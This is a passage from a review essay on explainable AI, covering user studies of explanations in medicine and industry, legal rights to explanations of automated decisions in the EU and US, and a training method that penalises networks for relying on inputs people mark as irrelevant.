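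Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used the weight of evidence to show people the evidence for and against each hypothesis. These people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation, although they under-relied slightly more than those who got a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants had to ask for the evidence, and many made little use of it. This would follow from Vasconcelos and colleagues' account if looking at the evidence didn't seem worth the effort.

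In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how much evidence people require before they say that a theme is present in a set of 16 words. The study had 290 participants, and the AI's recommendations were right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who had no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or evidence to explore without a recommendation. But people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per set, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9.

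Benk and Miller measured people's threshold for saying yes with a standard formula from psychology,

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

where *H* is the share of real themes that people accept, *F* is the share of false ones that they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 is neutral, and a higher score means that the person demands more evidence. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no more stable.

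Benk and Miller see the lower thresholds as a hidden bias that could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. The concern is fair, but people in this experiment started with a very cautious threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether a lower threshold is harmful depends on whether false alarms or misses are worse. In cancer screening, it would be welcome if doctors were missing too many tumours.

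### How few methods researchers test on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that most XAI methods are never tested in user studies. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, the participants had no special knowledge of the task, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Forcing designs and second opinions tended to improve reliance, while feature-based and example-based explanations had no clear effect.

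Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of what XAI systems offer their users. Hoffman started with 165 articles and kept the 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 that generated explanations automatically. He sorted their explanations into seven categories, starting with the surface features behind an output. Higher categories included examples of the AI's failures, diagnoses of why it failed, and tools for exploring its behaviour. In the highest category, users and the system adapt to each other through interaction.

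Most of the systems were in the lower categories. Hoffman judged that interactive adaptation, the category developers used least, helps people the most in making sense of an AI. The success of Dodge and colleagues' review procedure, in which people actively question the AI, somewhat supports that judgment. Showing how much the interaction itself contributes would require experiments that compare interactive and fixed explanations of the same model.

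## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Professionals may benefit more from explanations than crowd workers do. Researchers have tested this with hospital clinicians, factory workers and radiologists, mostly in experiments that simulate one part of the job.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a medical model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) tested whether this review protects patients from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

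Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including the patient's symptoms, lab results and chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with an AI's predictions, and the explanations were heatmaps over the X-rays.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who looked carefully had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

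The changes in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, except for the last row, which uses a figure reported by Healthcare Dive.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 77% |
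| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased model with heatmap | about −9 points | 64% |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps therefore did not serve the purpose set out in the guidance, even though the models' faults were blatant.

The experiment may underestimate how well clinicians would detect bias in practice. Each clinician saw only a few predictions from a biased model, and someone who used the model every day might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80. But a doctor on a busy ward has less time to study a heatmap than a volunteer filling in a survey.

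Better explanations of a sound model don't necessarily help either. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study of clinicians judging skin lesions, AI predictions alone raised average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent, and adding explanations produced no further significant gain.

### Where heatmaps helped

The strongest evidence that explanations help people at work comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Every participant saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

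The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, on a computer set up like the one they used at work. Everyone also saw a reference image of a faultless board. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

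Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they passed.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
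| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

As DARPA had hoped, heatmaps helped the factory workers accept more of the AI's good advice and reject more of its bad advice. The heatmaps did not slow them down, and 73.1 percent of the workers who had them achieved a higher balanced accuracy than the AI, which scored 95.6 percent.

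However, the figures for overruling the AI are based on very few mistakes. The AI's accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Workers with heatmaps therefore overruled it in about 126 of 130 decisions on those boards, and workers without them in about 95 of 110. The difference is statistically significant, but a different five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

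The radiologists' results look much more like those from the laboratory. Heatmaps made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that experts with heatmaps would overrule more of the AI's mistakes, but this happened only in the factory. The radiologists still improved overall because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

Heatmaps helped the radiologists raise fewer false alarms without missing more lesions. Judging from the table, radiologists with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77 percent of the X-rays without lesions, compared with 68 percent for those who saw only the score. The AI alone cleared 93 percent but missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions. Radiologists have good reason to be more cautious than the AI, since missing a possible cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

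Heatmaps probably helped most in the factory because workers could check the highlighted spot. If the heatmap marks one corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare it with the same corner of the reference image and usually see within seconds whether a component is missing. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding from maze tasks that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy.

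The heatmap also showed workers where the suspected defect was, which the score did not. Workers could use this information without knowing how the network had reached its score. A heatmap that misrepresented the network's reasoning could therefore be just as useful, provided it pointed to the defect.

Ease of checking seems to have mattered more than expertise. When the researchers repeated the factory task with crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, not much less than the 7.7 points for experienced staff.

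A lung lesion is harder to check because it can be small and ambiguous, and the radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. Respiratory failure is harder still, because clinicians have to combine the patient's history, lab tests and images and can't diagnose it from a single spot on an X-ray.

The factory's gains may not carry over to other settings for other reasons too. About 14 percent of the images in both experiments showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than these professionals normally see. The factory workers came from a single shift, and each person did the task once. Eight of the 56 participants did not finish on time or approved everything, though the results held when the researchers included people they had excluded.

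### Doctors and the public using similar tools

People increasingly use AI to interpret their own symptoms. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care doctors. Some participants saw only a prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can analyse images.

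The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The researchers arranged for the AI to classify ten of them correctly. AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, but the written explanations made people more dependent on the AI.

| Help from the AI | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
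|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would do better than the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. Overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some do more harm than others. For example, someone whom the AI wrongly reassures about a melanoma may not see a doctor until much later.

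People without medical training had little chance of spotting a bad explanation. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole was asymmetrical. This sounded right because asymmetry is a real warning sign. When the AI was correct, people also trusted poor written explanations more than poor heatmaps or poorly matched images.

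The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph, choosing from hundreds. Without AI, they put the right one first only 11.5 percent of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that this rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation as well. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that explanations harmed the doctors' accuracy. Written explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

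Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the doctors as catching the AI's mistakes. A likely reason is that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the explanation with their training. But these doctors were right only 11.5 percent of the time on their own, so they had little accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in roughly 79 percent of cases, yet even with its help the doctors put the right condition first only about a third of the time. They may have rejected its wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to follow its advice in general.

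When the AI was wrong, people in both groups who saw its suggestion before forming their own view did worse than those who decided first.

More recent evidence suggests that written reasons can help specialists. In a randomised experiment by Spitzer (2026), radiologists diagnosed patients from case descriptions and images with advice from a language model. Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 percent compared with a diagnosis alone, and by 9.7 percent compared with a list of possible diagnoses. Both differences were significant, though the first only narrowly. A radiologist can check each step against the images and the patient's history, which is much harder with a highlighted patch of lung.

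### The case against requiring explanations in medicine

Well before these results, the medical researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that the methods then available were unlikely to build justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about an individual patient. They recommended rigorous validation instead, on data from the developers' own setting and from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations for medical AI. Ghassemi also co-wrote the dermatology study.

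A heatmap shows which part of a scan influenced the model's output, but not which features of that part did. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) calls this the interpretability gap. The clinician has to fill it in, and will tend to assume that the model relied on whatever the clinician finds important. A highlighted patch of lung might reflect signs of infection or the position of a tube. If the clinician already suspects pneumonia, the heatmap will look like confirmation in both cases.

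HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related criticism that Babic and colleagues made in *Science* in 2021. They argue that post hoc explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. They make an exception for decisions where a fair procedure is especially important, such as allocating scarce dialysis machines, and would use an interpretable model for these even if it were somewhat less accurate.

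Jabbour and colleagues' experiment supports the case for validation. Clinicians mostly failed to recognise the age bias from the heatmaps, but a developer could have found it by checking how often the model diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80 who didn't have it. That test needs no heatmap and covers every patient in the sample.

Defenders of explanation don't usually dispute the need for validation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals should have both explanation and validation. They say the interpretability gap mostly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. An input from a patient's records, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction.

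This is a good point about images, but records are harder than it suggests. Age and blood pressure have clear meanings, but a doctor could still misread their scores, as in Haufe and colleagues' example. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision support, raises a similar concern that clinicians might mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because users need to understand a complicated device well enough to control its failures. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those doctors see in practice. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial, and help clinicians notice new problems after the trial ends.

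The case for using explanations before a trial is convincing, because developers have time to follow up a suspicious explanation with further tests. Using them afterwards depends on clinicians noticing faults, and most clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not. Cinà and colleagues propose better training, which they compare to teaching researchers to use p-values properly instead of abandoning them. Training may work, but before relying on it, hospitals would need evidence that trained clinicians catch more errors.

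Holm defends explanations on different grounds. Good medical practice requires doctors and patients to make many decisions together, and a patient can't take part properly without the relevant reasons. If an AI recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed, telling her that the system is very accurate gives her no way to weigh its advice against other treatments and what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients should make together.

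The patient clearly deserves reasons, but they needn't explain the model's computation. She would want to know how each treatment affects her chances of survival and her life afterwards. A doctor could tell her this from clinical evidence, much as IBM's designers showed doctors statements from medical papers. But if the model's output is the only evidence for the operation, Holm's objection is much harder to answer.

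### Explanations that users cannot check

Facebook attaches an automated explanation, headed "Why am I seeing this?", to advertisements. In 2018 Andreou and colleagues audited these explanations by placing advertisements themselves, so they knew whom each one targeted. They found the explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and location, an explanation gave at most one of the characteristics that the advertiser had selected, usually the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide its use of a sensitive characteristic by also selecting a very common one.

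A Facebook user cannot discover this, because only the company and the advertiser know the full list of criteria. The researchers could check the notices only by becoming advertisers. Checking was much easier for the Siemens workers, who needed about five seconds and a reference image that the factory already provided. A radiologist can compare a written reason with a scan, which takes some attention. Someone worried about a mole may need a dermatologist's appointment and perhaps a biopsy to find out whether a plausible explanation was wrong, and may have used the AI to avoid that appointment.

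These differences explain the results better than the form of the explanation does. Heatmaps helped greatly with circuit boards but hardly at all with biased diagnoses of respiratory failure. Written reasons helped radiologists but misled lay people when the AI was wrong. Companies could make some explanations easier to check, for example by letting independent auditors compare advertising notices with the real targeting data, but most users would still have to trust the auditors.

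### How little evidence comes from live use

Nearly all these studies used prepared cases, in which no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

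In the review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions or accuracy reported a positive effect, but some of that effect came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

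Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong, and two found a benefit. Both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder, such as presenting contrasting arguments. In another study, clinicians agreed with the AI in 86 percent of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists did in one of the better studies.

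Only one of the low-risk studies the reviewers found tested explanations during live care. In it, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heatmaps. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. The study can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions, and doctors who were already right would have had no reason to change their minds. Still, the result suggests that gains measured in a survey may disappear in an emergency department.

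Explanations can also slow professionals down, which short experiments can miss. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examined how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and accuracy, from diagnosis to treatment. Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps caused no delay, but their participants made one yes-or-no decision per image. An ophthalmologist who has to read an explanation, reconcile it with other tests and discuss treatment with the patient could easily lose time even if the diagnosis stays the same.

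Larger trials of medical AI are possible. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre, describes a randomised trial of generative AI with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The AI did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The trial tested the AI as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations. A trial of that size could measure their effect by giving explanations with the AI's advice to only some clinicians, chosen at random.

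## The legal record: explanations owed to people affected by decisions

Few of the explanations in the studies discussed so far reached the people affected by a system's decisions. Companies may disclose more when the law requires it. US lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused since the 1970s, long before explanation tools such as SHAP were in use, and people in the EU can ask how a company reached an automated decision about them. Court cases and official guidance make it fairly clear what people can demand, but there is much less evidence about what they usually get.

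### A €10 phone contract and the EU right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a company makes a serious decision about them solely by automated means. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Usually they can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. But the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some scholars then argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and that Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that its rights, taken together, required one in practice.

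The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

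The 2019 decision was final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough, so she sued again. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the agency's information was false. The agency had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but she had been refused on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

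An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the information CK would need included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Even if the system is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far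 different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The expert's list would have let a statistician recalculate the score. A short counterfactual is much easier to understand, but CK would have to trust the agency, which had apparently misinformed her once already. The ruling on trade secrets helps because a company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which can check an explanation that the applicant can't. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

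The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so its ruling sent the case back to the Vienna court to decide exactly what the agency owed CK. By then, more than five years had passed since she had first won, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

The GDPR right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other information, the applicant may still have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

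The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision even if automated processing is only part of assessing whether they can repay. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, these rules apply from 20 November 2026, which is too recent for any evidence of how lenders are responding.

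### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies even if the decision is only partly automated. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that software ranked the candidates and that the recruiter read only the top 50 applications. The employer could provide this useful information without an attribution method.

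It is unclear when this right starts to apply. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date of 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, and the law firm DLA Piper reports that the new date for this group of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. However, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that any provisions the amendment did not postpone still apply from August 2026. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one that sets out duties for high-risk systems, so the right has probably applied since August. If so, organisations may have to give people explanations for more than a year before they have to meet the high-risk duties that would help them produce good ones. But a court might decide that the right has little effect until those duties begin.

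Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it therefore doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does.

### From attribution to notice: one refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons, called a notice of adverse action, or to tell them how to get one. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the notice must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender considered. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or tick the nearest reason on a standard form. But it "need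 not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 600 points, the average applicant scores 640, and one applicant scores 570. The lender uses Shapley values to divide the 70-point gap between this applicant and the average among the model's inputs. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender can choose the principal reasons from a scoring system in several ways. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed.

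| Factor | Applicant against all applicants | Just-approved against all applicants | Applicant against just-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances at 85% of credit limits | −40 | −28 | −12 |
| Oldest account is two years old | −25 | −3 | −22 |
| Three credit applications in six months | −15 | −12 | −3 |
| Income of $52,000 | +10 | +3 | +7 |
| Total | −70 | −40 | −30 |

If we compare the applicant with all applicants, the main problem is the card balances, but if we compare them with people who only just passed, it is the short credit history, because most of those people had high balances too. Both answers are correct. In a real model with dozens of inputs, the choice of comparison group could also determine which reasons are listed at all.

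The lender then drops the positive scores and matches each of the others to a reason code, a standard phrase for notices. The applicant reads something like: "Balances too high compared with credit limits. Length of credit history. Too many recent applications for credit."

These reasons are specific and true, but the applicant doesn't learn how much each one counted or how close the refusal was. They can't erase past applications or make an account older, except by waiting. They can pay down the cards, but the notice doesn't specify by how much, and even the −40 in the table wouldn't tell them, since a Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of a change. If the lender reran the model with balances at 30 percent of the limits, it might find a gain of 22 points. An applicant who paid the balances down to that level would then score 592 and be refused again, after doing what the first notice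 seemed to suggest.

The same software could calculate that lower balances and six months without new applications would together bring the score to 604. The Court of Justice suggested this sort of statement in CK's case, and it would cost the lender very little, but US rules don't require it.

### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. It warned in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's position. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) noted that some lenders now use data from consumer surveillance, and that some of this data has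 no intuitive link to whether a person will repay.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars interpreted existing law, so withdrawing them did not end the duty to give accurate reasons, but lenders lost the clearest official statement that the duty applies to complex models. Liput (2026) reports in a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the Bureau issued a new circular in May 2026 with much the same message. The description is so close to the 2022 circular that the column may be describing that one instead.

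Other changes in 2026 may make the notices less useful for challenging discrimination. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) reports amendments affecting liability for disparate impact, when a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. An applicant might learn from a notice that a model penalises something common in their community, but have weaker grounds for a claim. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets has also criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. The group says the guidance fails to address fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

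### Are the notices accurate, and do they help?

There is little direct evidence on either question. Usually only the lender can check a notice's accuracy by comparing it with the model. CK's case shows that an explanation can be badly wrong and that it may take a court to find out, but one dispute can't show how often this happens.

Górski thinks that technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies comply with the rules on paper without telling people anything they can act on. In Górski's example, a refused applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40 percent towards the rejection. This is an informed opinion, based on legal analysis and Górski's experience of building such systems, and not a measurement. The explanation in the example could still be useful, because the applicant may have grounds for an age discrimination claim.

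The duty to explain may also protect applicants who never read the notice. The CFPB's circular quotes a court's reasoning that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. Congress also wanted applicants to be able to correct wrong information that a lender had acted on. Both aims are plausible, and a notice can serve them even if it doesn't help anyone plan a better application. But the rules for correcting a record can be confusing. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused because of their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record.

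### Loomis: a secret score that survived a challenge

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin criticises, and they rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. The developer treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

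In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he had seen his risk score and could check the answers and public records behind it, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It required sentencing reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals.

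Checking the inputs is useful, since Rudin's calculation suggests that typing errors in COMPAS questionnaires could be common. But Loomis could not find out whether correcting an answer would have changed his score, or argue that the tool gave some factor too much weight. The warnings went to the judge, who knew no more than Loomis did about how the tool worked. It is also hard for an appeal court to establish that a score made no difference once a judge has read it.

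### England's exam grades: a simple rule that people rejected

When the pandemic stopped exams in England in 2020, the algorithm that Newman cites set school grades instead. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, describes how it worked in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to matching the school's grades from earlier years. If hardly anyone at a school had ever earned a top grade, its best pupil was unlikely to get one, however good their work.

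Classes with too few pupils for reliable statistics were exempt, which mostly helped wealthy private schools. The algorithm marked down many thousands of pupils, particularly at state schools in poorer areas, and some lost university places. After a few days of uproar, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

Unlike CK and Loomis, the pupils got the decision reversed, partly because the rule was simple enough for newspapers to describe and affected a great many people at once. Explaining a single pupil's grade would have been much less effective. A pupil told "your school's past results lowered your grade" might have suspected bad luck, whereas the overall rule showed that the unfairness was systematic. The explanation succeeded in giving people understanding and a collective kind of control, even though trust collapsed.

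Coyle instead points to a conflict between the government's aims of preventing grade inflation at every school and treating each pupil fairly. Politicians can often leave such conflicts vague, but an algorithm needs a precise objective. In Coyle's example of emergency loans to businesses in the pandemic, officials can agree on criteria without deciding whether the aim is to save jobs or to get the money back, but anyone automating the decision has to choose. Explaining the model afterwards can't settle a conflict that the politicians avoided.

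Some scholars welcome this pressure to be explicit because it lets the public debate the real trade-off. Coyle is more doubtful, because compromises often depend on people not looking too closely at contradictions, and thinks governments should first make their institutions trustworthy. The exam case seems to favour the scholars, since Coyle notes that the government had not announced its aim beforehand and that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had. Explaining the aim before results day would have been more useful than any later explanation of the grades.

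### Should the law require explanations at all?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that it generally should not, at least for post hoc methods. They first object that these explanations are not unique, so a person can't safely plan around the one they receive. The refusal above is a mild example, since two acceptable comparisons gave different main reasons. They also call the explanations "insincere-by-design", because they may not identify what actually led to the decision. People therefore can't use them, they argue, to judge whether anyone is to blame for the outcome. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between an interpretable model and a more accurate black box, and to accept the drawbacks of their choice.

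This argument is strong against a law that a company could satisfy by providing LIME scores, but weaker against the duties described here. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people put their case and contest the decision. To do that, CK needed to know what data the agency had used and why its assessment contradicted the score it had sent her, but she did not need an account of every calculation. A checked counterfactual would also be useful to her, even if other changes would have worked too.

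Górski would go further and require both a technical explanation and a justification, meaning reasons that would make the decision acceptable under legal and social norms. For example, a lender might say that it refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of their income, and that this applicant's would take 46 percent. The applicant can then dispute the 46 percent figure or argue that the limit is unreasonable. But a company could offer a respectable justification when its model relied on something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The US rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered guards against this, so the two requirements work best together.

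Colorado will require banks to make disclosures that don't depend on an explanation method. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data it used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. Babic and Cohen's objections don't apply to a list of data, and an applicant with an error in their file could benefit at once. An applicant whose data are correct will be in much the same position as Loomis, able to check every input but not how the model used it.

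## Attempts to correct or steer models through explanations

An applicant rejected by a model can at best contest the decision, but the company's engineers can change the model. If an explanation helps them change it so that it behaves better on new data, XAI has given them a form of control. They might not have needed the explanation, though, since better data or direct testing can often fix the same fault.

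### Penalising a network for using the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a way to build corrections into training in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and the training procedure minimises

$$\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

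The first term is the usual prediction error, where *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the network assigns to each class. In the second term, *A* is 1 for an input that the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to that input, much like a plain saliency map. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

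Most of the experiments set λ₁ to 1,000. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.02 then adds 0.4 to the total loss, as much as giving the correct answer a probability of only 67 percent would add. The network can usually reach a lower loss by using other evidence.

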